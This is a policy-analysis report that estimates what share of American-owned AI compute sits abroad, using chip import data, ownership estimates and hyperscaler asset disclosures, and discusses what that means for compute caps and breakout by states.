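# American-controlled AI compute outside the United States: how much there is, how much there could be by 2030, and what it means for a US breakout

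## What counts as American-controlled AI compute abroad?

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies own most of it and keep some of it in other countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips and data centers, calls building abroad "fairly common" among the largest American technology firms. The amount held abroad matters for arms control as well as for business, because if states ever agree to limit AI training, it will matter where the chips are and who controls them. Published estimates differ widely, partly because researchers define "American" differently and count in different units.

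An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A data center is a building or campus that supplies such chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale. In this report, they are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta are also cloud companies, meaning they rent computing to outside customers over the internet. Neoclouds are younger, smaller cloud companies that concentrate on AI. The largest is the American firm CoreWeave.

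A compute cap is an international limit on how much computing may go into training an AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a simple ceiling, which the parties can raise once agreed conditions hold. The usual measure is FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). No such cap is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The 10^24 ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four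 times as much.

Breakout is a state's rush to train a forbidden model after it leaves or breaks the cap. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the old deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay of September 2026, applies the idea to AI and notes that a party with more chips moves faster from one stage of capability to the next. The number of chips also grows while everyone complies. In an illustrative model from the economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), compute doubles every six months during a pause. A rival that starts six months behind the paused leader needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years in. The speed of a government's breakout therefore depends on how many chips it can actually command, and its command of chips on foreign soil is in doubt.

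### Four parties to one site

An AI data center involves four roles, which different companies can fill. The site owner owns the land, the buildings and the power connection. The chip owner owns the chips. The operator installs the software, holds the administrator accounts and replaces what breaks. The customer sends the work, which for an AI laboratory means training runs and answers to users. Google fills all four roles when it trains its own models in its own building. At a site in the Gulf or in Norway, the roles may be split among four companies from three countries.

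Each role gives a different kind of control over the site. Either the landlord or its government can block access to the site and cut the power. The chip owner decides who can rent the chips and what happens to them when a contract ends. The operator can stop a job or lock a customer out, possibly from another continent. The customer knows what the chips are computing and usually ends up with the trained model.

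International law splits along similar lines. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, which favours the host government. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, which gives Washington a claim on an American operator in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far that second claim reaches. It uses public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, to record who did what in each.

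| American companies' role, projects outside the US | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Any role (operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier) | 27% | 68% | 41% | 93% |

The same projects are 18% American or 93% American, depending on the row and column of the table. The 93% is a poor measure of control because it includes projects where an American firm only supplied the hardware. The 48% with American operators is more useful, though probably too low, since projects with 36% of the value had no identifiable operator and American firms ran about three quarters of the rest. Richardson and colleagues combined this result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's hyperscale data center capacity is in the United States.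 They used that figure as the American share of all computing capacity. On that basis, Washington can reach 54% of the world's capacity by territory alone, and 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or 76%, if it can also reach American operators abroad. They call this a rough approximation. It treats dollars of announced investment as if they were computing power.

These percentages are the American share of compute abroad. The offshore share is the fraction of American-controlled compute that is abroad, and it also depends on whether one counts by owner, operator or customer, even if no chips move. In an invented example, American companies own 100 units of compute, 80 at home and 20 abroad, so the offshore share by owner is 20%. An Emirati firm owns another 10 units abroad that American companies operate and use, which makes the share by operator 30 out of 110, or 27%. Counting by customer adds 8 units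 abroad that Americans rent from a European owner and removes 5 American-owned units abroad that Chinese customers use, so the share becomes 33 out of 113, or 29%.

### Four cases

| Site | Land and power | Chips | Operator | Customer | American-controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud region in the Gulf | Amazon or a local landlord | Amazon | Amazon | Many firms, local and foreign | Yes, by owner and operator |
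| Stargate UAE | G42 | No owner named at launch | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and other approved firms | By operator and customer; by owner, open |
| European-owned site rented to an American company | European company | European company | European company | American company | By customer only |
| American-owned site in Southeast Asia rented to a Chinese company | American company or a local landlord | American company | American company | Chinese company | By owner and operator; the use is Chinese |

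A cloud region is a cluster of large, connected data centers. Amazon's regions are the easy case because Amazon buys the chips, runs them and rents them out by the hour. Richardson and colleagues count its cloud arm as an American operator by default. Counting compute by who uses it would mean dividing each region among its customers, who can be anyone, and outsiders can't see how much each one uses.

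Stargate UAE, part of OpenAI's Stargate data center programme, is hard to classify because OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, does not specify who will own the chips. It lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners in a 1 gigawatt (GW) cluster, with 200 megawatts (MW) expected to go live in 2026. The cluster belongs to a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, builds the campus, and American companies help operate it. The two governments say they reserve the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. A count of American compute by owner would include the cluster if Oracle owns the chips but exclude it if G42 does, even with American companies as tenants. The project could one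 day hold several hundred thousand chips.

Arrangements like the European-owned site are common on a smaller scale. Microsoft gets some of its computing from neoclouds, some of which are European, such as Nscale in London. An American company can use those chips for as long as the contract runs. In the last case, the owner is American and the user is Chinese. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, so a Chinese firm may train a model in, say, Malaysia on American-owned chips that it could not legally import. Those chips count as American by ownership, and the American owner keeps them after the Chinese firm stops renting.

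### Why the owner of the chips decides

Under this report's main definition, compute is American-controlled if a company headquartered in the United States owns the accelerators. We use ownership partly because it is easier to measure than use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates who owns the world's accelerators, company by company, but no dataset of similar scope covers who uses them. Google, for example, does not publish how its chips are divided among its AI laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. Tracking a few owners also covers most of the total, since the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

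Counting chips by owner also avoids double counting. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. Adding the developers' compute to the cloud companies' would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI therefore credits rented chips to the cloud company, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists clusters under their owner or operator, not their tenants.

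Defining control by ownership has weaknesses. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without legal or financial criteria, and some sites credited to a technology company belong partly to outside investors, as Meta's planned Hyperion data center will. Legal ownership of a chip may also be worth little if another country's soldiers control the site. A census by Oxford researchers, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, uses a stricter test, under which a country has the highest level of "compute sovereignty" only where the data center is on its territory and a domestically owned company operates it. Every American site abroad fails that test, a fair warning that ownership may not secure control in a crisis. The test does not help with counting chips, though, and ownership remains the best basis for that. Where including chips that Americans only operate or rent would change a figure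 much, that figure needs its own label.

### Units, and why they disagree

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. 8-bit numbers are low-precision but good enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and networking, so two fleets with equal totals can perform quite differently in a training run.

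Gigawatts measure electricity. Builders like to use them because they often have to secure power first, and some announcements give no other figure. But newer chips do more with each watt, so a gigawatt of 2023 chips holds less compute than a gigawatt of 2026 chips. The compute a dollar buys changes even faster. Epoch AI finds that the performance each dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by 49% a year on average since 2023. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on chips for foreign sites in 2024 and $10 billion on chips for American sites in 2026 would have half its chip spending abroad but only about 31% of its compute, because each 2026 dollar bought about 2.2 times as much. Total investment is a less precise measure still, since it includes land and construction, whose costs vary from country to country.

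Counting sites is the worst method, because it wrongly suggests that most AI compute is abroad. The Oxford census found 132 public cloud regions with AI accelerators, of which 26, or 20%, were in the United States. Measures of compute give a much higher US share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers there. Synergy's 54% is the US share of hyperscale data center capacity, not of AI chips.

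### From power to chips

Announcements give capacity in megawatts, which can be roughly converted into chips. A 200 MW phase, the size of the first one at Stargate UAE, would hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. This is IT power, the electricity the computers draw. The chip itself uses about 1.4 kW, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. At 2 kW a chip, 1 GW of IT power supports about 500,000 chips and 5 GW about 2.5 million.

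This report counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, an estimate based on comparable chips' 8-bit performance, which keeps the result comparable with the ownership data. At that rate, 1 GW of IT power is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The comparable chips are Google's TPUs. The TPUv7 rates 2.3, and the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Google's supplier shipped in the third quarter of 2026 average 2.5, by Epoch AI's count. The US export-control scale gives a higher ratio of 3.8. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, lists a 1,400-watt chip that fits the GB300's description with a score of 60,000 on that scale. The H100's score is 15,800, which follows from Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), where 790 million points equal roughly 50,000 H100s. But the scale uses a chip's best result at any precision, and the GB300 is especially strong at 4-bit arithmetic, so 3.8 is too high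 for a unit based on 8-bit operations.

Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. For a 1.4 kW chip, that is 2.8 kW, or 1.4 times the IT power. An efficient new site probably draws less, so the right-hand columns below are somewhat cautious.

| Stated power | GB300 chips, if it is IT power | H100-equivalents | GB300 chips, if it is facility power | H100-equivalents |
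|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 100,000 | 250,000 | 71,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 GW | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 360,000 | 0.9 million |
| 5 GW | 2.5 million | 6.25 million | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |

The Commerce Department describes the Abu Dhabi campus as "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", which fits either reading. The two readings differ by about 700,000 chips, more than a gigawatt of IT power could run.

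## What do chip shipments and ownership records say about how much is abroad now?

No published dataset lists American-owned AI chips by country. Epoch AI estimates where the world's AI chips are and, separately, who owns them, but its ownership data doesn't cover where each owner's chips are located. If American companies own more of the world's compute than is located in the United States, the difference must be abroad. On the latest figures, that difference is about 10% of the world's compute, or about 13% of what American companies own. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one large, uncertain number from another, and anything from 10% to 20% is plausible.

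### Where the chips went

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database launched in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate how much AI compute each country has received since 2022. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the finished processor to its memory, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. Most of the world's supply therefore leaves from Taiwan, so its exports are a good place to start counting. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers cross no border, so Epoch AI adds them from production figures.

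In principle, the number of chips in a country is what it imports plus what it makes, minus what it exports. Chips differ greatly in computing power, so each has to be weighted by its power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's results, reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. By those figures, the average chip that reached China had about half the power of the average chip that went elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker models.

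The United States received about 72% of the compute delivered between 2022 and June 2026, and China received or made about 10%. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Epoch AI's summary does not break down the 18%, so it doesn't show how much is in places like the Gulf or Japan. The American share has been rising.

| Period | US share of new AI compute | Rest of the world, including China |
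|---|---|---|
| Each year, 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% | 37–40% |
| 2025 | about 72% | about 28% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% | 22% |
| Whole period | about 72% | about 28% |

The yearly figures in the table come from the newsletter Banyan Hill. Epoch AI's own summary gives only the total, but the yearly figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI's overview *AI chips* puts growth in the compute of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had grown at that rate since 2022, 24% of all the compute sold by June 2026 would date from 2022 to 2024, 39% from 2025 and 37% from the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these percentages gives 0.24 × 61.5% + 0.39 × 72% + 0.37 × 78%, which is 72%. Sales grew faster than that in 2023, so the early years should count for a little less, but this barely changes the result. This check doesn't prove the yearly figures right,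 but it would probably have revealed an error in the newsletter's copying.

The amount of compute going abroad can rise even as the foreign share falls. If total sales grew 2.5 times over a year while the foreign share fell from 28% to 22%, deliveries outside the United States still nearly doubled (2.5 × 22/28 = 1.96). Foreign sites are growing quickly, though more slowly than American ones.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the US share of known AI supercomputers at 75% in March 2025, when Britain, Germany and Japan, once supercomputing powers, had only marginal roles. The yearly shares above imply that the United States had received about 64% of all AI compute by then. The gap suggests that large clusters, which the supercomputer dataset covers, were more concentrated in the United States than AI chips in general. It could also exist because researchers find American clusters more easily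 than foreign ones.

### Re-exports and smuggling

Many chips reach their final country by way of another, so customs data can be misread as placing them in the wrong one. Mexico is the largest case. Factories there assemble servers, the computers that house the chips, and send most of them to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* cites a study by the Mexican bank Banamex, which found that Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%. Suppose Taiwan ships 100 chips to a Mexican factory, which builds them into servers and sends 95 on to Texas. A count of Taiwan's exports would place all 100 in Mexico, and adding Mexican and American imports would give 195 chips. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives the right answer, 95 in the United States and five in Mexico.

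Raw trade totals can be badly misleading for this reason. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, a report from a trade-data site, ranks Hong Kong as the largest importer of processor chips in 2023, ahead of China, Singapore and South Korea, but notes that Hong Kong mainly passes goods on. The customs category also includes ordinary processors, so AI chips are only part of the total.

Even careful netting can be wrong, because it requires estimating how many AI chips a shipment of servers contains. If Mexico's share of the AI chips in American server imports roughly matches its share of the servers, about a quarter of the world's new AI compute recently passed through Mexico on its way to the United States (34.5% of 72%). Assigning a tenth of that to the wrong country would change the American share by about 2.5 percentage points.

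Smuggling mostly affects the figures for the other countries. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's figures would count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, even though China's customs office recorded their arrival. Goods hidden from both customs offices would also be counted as still in the transit country.

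Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million at the time. Smuggled chips were therefore about 3% of the stock, or 8% at the top of the range. If the import data counted all of them as being in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, the true share outside the United States and China would be about 15% rather than 18%.

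The import data probably already count many of the smuggled chips as being in China. By Epoch AI's count of legal purchases, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the median smuggling estimate brings that to nearly 9%. The import data give about 10%, which would be hard to explain if they missed most of the smuggled chips. Whether or not the import data include them, smuggled chips change the American share of world compute only if they entered the United States first or a buyer falsely declared the United States as their destination.

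Chinese rentals of computing abroad don't affect counts of chips by location or by owner, since the chips don't move or change owner. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, which suggests that use is hard to measure.

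Shipment records may improve. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month. The Commerce Department should therefore start to receive monthly data on American-owned chips going to those five countries, which outside researchers lack. However, ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, and the reports will not necessarily be public.

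### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by first estimating how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mostly from company accounts and analysts' price figures, and then dividing those chips among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many customers and seldom discloses how much each one bought.

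For most of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, without Meta. It uses analysts' estimates to split the half among them, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Based on this comparison, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center output from 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025, because at 11% chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. Its other 2025 estimates are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

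Epoch AI acknowledges that the division of chips between, for example, Amazon and Google is partly guesswork. Errors in that split hardly affect the estimated offshore share, which depends only on the American total, and Nvidia's own statements constrain that total.

With custom chips included, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is well above their share of Nvidia's sales, mainly because Google keeps so many of its own chips. TPUs account for nearly 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

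About 24% of the world's compute then belongs neither to the five hyperscalers nor to legal Chinese buyers, and some of its owners are American. CoreWeave is probably the biggest of these, with 850 MW of active data center capacity according to Epoch AI. As a rule of thumb, a site draws twice the rated power of its accelerators, so CoreWeave's sites could hold chips rated at 425 MW in total. That is enough for about 600,000 H100s, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts each, or for GB300s equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, since they do more per watt. CoreWeave therefore owned about 3 to 4% of the world's compute, assuming that AI chips fill its sites.

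Epoch AI thinks that xAI, which SpaceX bought, probably owned somewhat less than CoreWeave at the end of 2025. If the two together had about 6%, the American total reaches 77%. The remaining 18% belongs to many owners. The American ones include the neocloud Lambda, Tesla, firms that buy chips for their own use, and the US national laboratories, which are simplest to count with the companies. Others are foreign, such as the neoclouds Nebius and Nscale. Many "sovereign AI" projects are also foreign-owned. Nvidia uses that term for computing that other governments support, which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, and some of those companies may be American. The 18% also includes the smuggled chips, since Epoch AI's main Chinese figure leaves them out.

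The American total is 80% if Americans own only 3 of these 18 points. That is a cautious assumption, and the true total may well be higher.

### From two shares to one

The calculation needs three quantities. Let L be the share of the world's AI compute that stands in the United States, f the part of that compute that foreigners own, and O the share of the world's compute that Americans own anywhere. Americans own L × (1 − f) at home. They own O − L × (1 − f) abroad, and dividing by O gives

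offshore share = 1 − L × (1 − f) / O.

If the United States hosts 72% of the world's compute (L), foreigners own 3% of that (f), and Americans own 80% of the world's compute (O), then American-owned compute inside the United States is 0.72 × 0.97 = 69.8% of the world total. Americans own another 10.2% of the world total abroad, which is 12.7% of all American-owned compute.

L comes from the import data, and O comes from the ownership data plus the estimate above. There is no published figure for f. Some foreign neoclouds and other foreign companies run chips in the United States, and 3% is a guess at their share. If the world's stock grew at the sales rate given earlier, it would have been about 32 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, and 3% of the American part would be about 700,000, roughly what CoreWeave owned half a year earlier. A share of 3% seems possible, but so do 1% and 6%.

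| Assumption | L | f | O | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 72% | 3% | 80% | 12.7% |
| Americans own one point less | 72% | 3% | 79% | 11.6% |
| Americans own one point more | 72% | 3% | 81% | 13.8% |
| Americans own five points more | 72% | 3% | 85% | 17.8% |
| No foreign owners in the US | 72% | 0% | 80% | 10.0% |
| Twice as many foreign owners in the US | 72% | 6% | 80% | 15.4% |
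| US share as it stood at the end of 2025 | 68% | 3% | 80% | 17.6% |

A one-point change in O moves the offshore share by about one point. A one-point change in L moves it by about 1.2 points in the opposite direction, so the possible error over Mexican servers would by itself shift the share by 3 points. The formula is this sensitive because the compute Americans own at home is close to everything they own, so a small error in either number is a large part of the difference between them.

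The last row of the table corrects a mismatch in dates. The 72% includes deliveries up to June 2026, when the US share was at its highest, but the ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. Using the yearly shares and the same growth rate, the United States had received about 68% of the world's compute by the end of 2025, which gives an offshore share of nearly 18%. The other way to match the dates is to bring O forward to mid-2026. The hyperscalers gained 8 points in the seven quarters to the end of 2025, and if they gained 2 more by then, O would be 82% and the offshore share about 15%. They may not have gained any, since Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Both corrections raise the estimate, so 13% is more likely to be too low than too high.

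Only 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. If Americans owned all of that and the 69.8% in the United States, the offshore share of their compute would reach its ceiling of about 20%. They certainly don't own all the compute abroad, since sovereign projects and European and Asian cloud companies own some of it. The ceiling depends on the same import data, though, and would be about 25% using the figures for the end of 2025.

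Ten percent of 32 million is about 3 million H100-equivalents. If its builders finish the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, that one site could hold 4.5 to 6.25 million, more than all the AI compute that American companies now own abroad.

### A check against data center projects

The survey of 775 foreign data center projects by Richardson and colleagues allows an estimate of the offshore share that doesn't use the 80% figure. Applying its figure for American-operated AI projects, 56% of investment value, to the 18% of world compute outside the United States and China gives 10.1% of world compute. Adding the 69.8% at home brings the American total to 79.9%, of which about 13% is offshore.

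The estimate agrees with the base case more closely than its inputs justify. The 80% in the formula is a round number that could be off by several points in either direction. The check also still takes the 18% and the 69.8% from Epoch AI's import data, so if those data are wrong, both estimates are wrong. The survey does test whether Americans could control a little more than half of the compute in third countries, and it suggests that this is plausible.

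The survey's records stop at the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced and before most of the chips now in use were made. It includes planned projects, some of which will never be built. Its 56% figure is a share of dollars and counts operators, not owners, so it only roughly indicates how much compute Americans own.

The largest source of error is probably the projects with no identified operator. If Americans run about three quarters of these projects, as they do of the rest, their share of the compute in third countries would be nearer 75% and the offshore share about 16%. If their share is instead 48%, the survey's figure for data centers of all kinds, the offshore share would be 11%. The project data therefore support the same broad range as the chip records and do not narrow it. The other source is company accounts, which list some assets by country.

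## What do American companies' accounts say about how much is abroad?

The five hyperscalers report holding about 28% of their long-lived assets outside the United States, or about 24% without Microsoft, which sorts its assets differently. Both shares are roughly twice the 13% estimated from chip records. But the accounts cover offices, warehouses and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and most of the differences between the two measures make the accounts' share too high for AI compute. A quarter is therefore probably an upper limit on the offshore share.

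### What the companies disclose

Long-lived assets are things a company expects to use for years, such as land, buildings, servers and power equipment. American accounting rules require a listed company to split them between its home country and the rest of the world, and to name any foreign country with a material share. The split appears in a note near the end of the Form 10-K, the annual report filed with the US stock-market regulator. Most hyperscalers report two numbers a year, one for the United States and one for everywhere else.

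That note is the only public evidence on the location of their equipment that auditors check; nobody audits shipment estimates or announcements of new sites. The auditor's opinion in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers the financial statements and their notes, and describes testing samples of evidence to obtain reasonable assurance that the figures contain no material misstatement. But the audited figures are in dollars and don't count chips, and each company defines for itself what it counts and where.

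The *Form 10-K* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts property and equipment after depreciation, the gradual write-off of an asset's cost over its useful life. It also counts assets held under operating leases, which are ordinary rentals, for example of a building. Amazon (2026) counts the same two things. Oracle (2026) leaves out intangible assets, including goodwill, which is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the assets bought.

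Microsoft leaves out only financial instruments and tax assets, so its total appears to include goodwill from takeovers. It also sorts assets by the location of the legal entity that controls them, not by where the machines are. Servers in Ohio owned by an Irish subsidiary would count as foreign, and servers in Sweden owned by the American parent would count as American. The error could go either way, so Microsoft's foreign share is a weak guide to where its data centers are.

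Meta's foreign figure comes from *Rest of the world — Long-Lived Assets*, a page on the financial data site OpenCapital. The best available total is Meta's reported net property and equipment, which excludes operating leases. The foreign figure may include them, so dividing it by the total gives an upper limit on the share of Meta's property and equipment that is abroad.

| Company | Year-ends | Abroad, earlier year | Share | Abroad, later year | Share |
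|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Dec 2024, Dec 2025 | $45.6bn of $184.6bn | 24.7% | $66.5bn of $261.8bn | 25.4% |
| Amazon | Dec 2024, Dec 2025 | $87.2bn of $328.8bn | 26.5% | $121.2bn of $443.1bn | 27.4% |
| Meta | Dec 2024, Dec 2025 | $18.8bn of $121.3bn | at most 15.5% | $23.4bn of $176.4bn | at most 13.3% |
| Oracle | May 2025, May 2026 | $14.7bn of $60.1bn | 24.4% | $30.5bn of $133.3bn | 22.9% |
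| Microsoft | June 2025, June 2026 | $141.8bn of $371.9bn | 38.1% | $175.2bn of $475.5bn | 36.8% |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 23.9% of their assets abroad at the earlier dates and 23.8% at the later ones, although their assets grew by almost half in between. The share abroad rose slightly at Alphabet and Amazon and fell slightly at Meta and Oracle.

The accounts give little detail about which countries are involved. Amazon states that no foreign country held as much as 10% of its total, or $44.3 billion, at the end of 2025, so its $121.2 billion abroad must be spread over at least three countries. Oracle gives separate figures for each country that supplies more than 3% of its revenue. In May 2026 it had $3.9 billion of assets in Britain, $3.2 billion in Japan and $2.4 billion in Germany. The remaining $21.0 billion abroad was in "other countries", up from $7.8 billion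 a year earlier, and those countries accounted for 83% of the growth in Oracle's foreign assets. Since the list depends on sales, a country where Oracle builds a great deal but sells little would be in that group. Large AI sites for customers elsewhere would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary expansion across dozens of smaller markets.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's figure covers online retail as well as its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Including retail probably lowers the figure, because only about 20% of retail property belonged to the segment outside North America at the end of 2025 ($30.6 billion, compared with $122.0 billion for the North American segment).

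A rough subtraction gives the cloud arm's share. Amazon's $121.2 billion abroad includes the $30.6 billion of foreign retail property, some part of its $86.1 billion of operating leases, and warehouses in Canada and Mexico, which belong to the North American segment. Suppose that a third of the leases and 5% of the North American property are abroad. That leaves

121.2 − 30.6 − 28.7 − 6.1 = $55.8 billion,

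or 29% of AWS's $190.1 billion of property. If half of the leases are abroad, the result is 22%. Amazon also allots its servers to segments by use, so some of the servers it credits to foreign retail may really stand in the United States, which would make the cloud share a little higher. AWS is probably about as foreign as Amazon as a whole. It also accounted for 76% of the growth in the company's property in 2025, so what it builds increasingly decides the total.

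### Where the growth went

The stock of assets changes slowly because it includes everything a company bought years ago and has not yet written off. Growth over the latest year is a better guide to where companies are building now.

| Company | Growth abroad | Total growth | Foreign share of growth | Foreign share of stock at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $20.9bn | $77.2bn | 27.0% | 24.7% |
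| Amazon | $34.0bn | $114.3bn | 29.7% | 26.5% |
| Meta | $4.6bn | $55.1bn | about 8% | at most 15.5% |
| Oracle | $15.8bn | $73.1bn | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| Microsoft | $33.3bn | $103.6bn | 32.2% | 38.1% |
| All five | $108.6bn | $423.3bn | 25.7% | 28.9% |

Foreign assets are growing by large amounts even where their share of the total is falling. Oracle's foreign assets more than doubled in a year, but its American assets grew faster, from $45.4 billion to $102.7 billion. The foreign share of Microsoft's asset growth fell from 37.7% in the year to June 2025 to 32.2% the next year, so its building seems to have shifted towards the United States. Microsoft's growth figures are more useful than its totals, which include goodwill. Goodwill barely changes in a year without a big takeover, so subtracting one year's total from the next mostly removes it.

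Growth in net assets is not quite the same as spending, since companies also have to replace what they write off. Let N be the growth in net assets, g the foreign share of that growth, D the year's depreciation and s the foreign share of the stock at the start of the year. If assets at home and abroad lose value at the same rate, then

foreign share of spending = (g × N + s × D) / (N + D).

This is a weighted average, so the true share of spending lies between the values in the last two columns of the table. Amazon's depreciation in 2025 was $41.9 billion, so its share was (34.0 + 0.265 × 41.9) / (114.3 + 41.9), or 29%. Alphabet's share must lie between 24.7% and 27.0%.

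Exchange rates distort these figures too, because companies convert foreign property into dollars at the rate on the last day of the year. The share of Amazon's growth that was abroad rose from 12.5% in 2024 to 29.7% in 2025, which seems too big a jump for construction alone. Additions minus depreciation should have raised its net property by $53.7 billion in 2024 and $100.5 billion in 2025, but the actual rises were $48.5 billion and $104.4 billion. A strong dollar at the end of 2024 and a weaker one a year later would explain much of both gaps, though sales of property probably account for some of the first. It is safer to use the two years together, when 24% of Amazon's growth was abroad ($40.5 billion of $166.4 billion).

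Microsoft has less of this problem. It records such currency effects under "translation adjustments and other", which came to a loss of only $160 million in the year to June 2026.

### What companies have said about their spending

In January 2025 Microsoft said it planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its fiscal year to June 2025, more than half of it in the United States. The foreign share could therefore be anything up to just under half. These figures were plans and had not been audited.

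In that fiscal year, Microsoft's long-lived assets grew by $70.5 billion, of which $44.0 billion, or 62%, was in the United States. The formula above gives nearly the same American share for spending, because the foreign shares of growth and of stock were both about 38%. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement, but it is only a partial test because the accounts cover the whole company and sort assets by legal entity. In the following year, the American share of the growth rose to 68%. If Microsoft's AI data centers followed the company-wide pattern, about a third of their cost is now abroad, but the American share may well be higher for AI data centers than for the rest of the company.

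The other companies' filings don't show how much of the year's spending was abroad, because their geographic notes list only the assets held at the end of the year. Amazon divides its spending by business. Of the $142.4 billion of property it added in 2025, $96.5 billion was for AWS and $7.6 billion was for retail outside North America. The AWS figure isn't split between the United States and other countries.

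### Why the accounts and the chip counts differ

Ordinary cloud computing is more spread out than AI, which probably explains most of the gap. Companies put ordinary servers near their customers, partly for speed and partly because some customers want their data to stay in their own country. Training runs don't need to be near customers. In Synergy's count of hyperscale capacity of all kinds, mentioned earlier, 54% is in the United States, compared with 72% of AI compute in the shipment records. The two datasets differ in method, and Synergy's includes foreign companies, but an 18-point difference is hard to attribute to method alone. Since the companies' accounts mix both kinds of server, they overstate the foreign share of AI chips.

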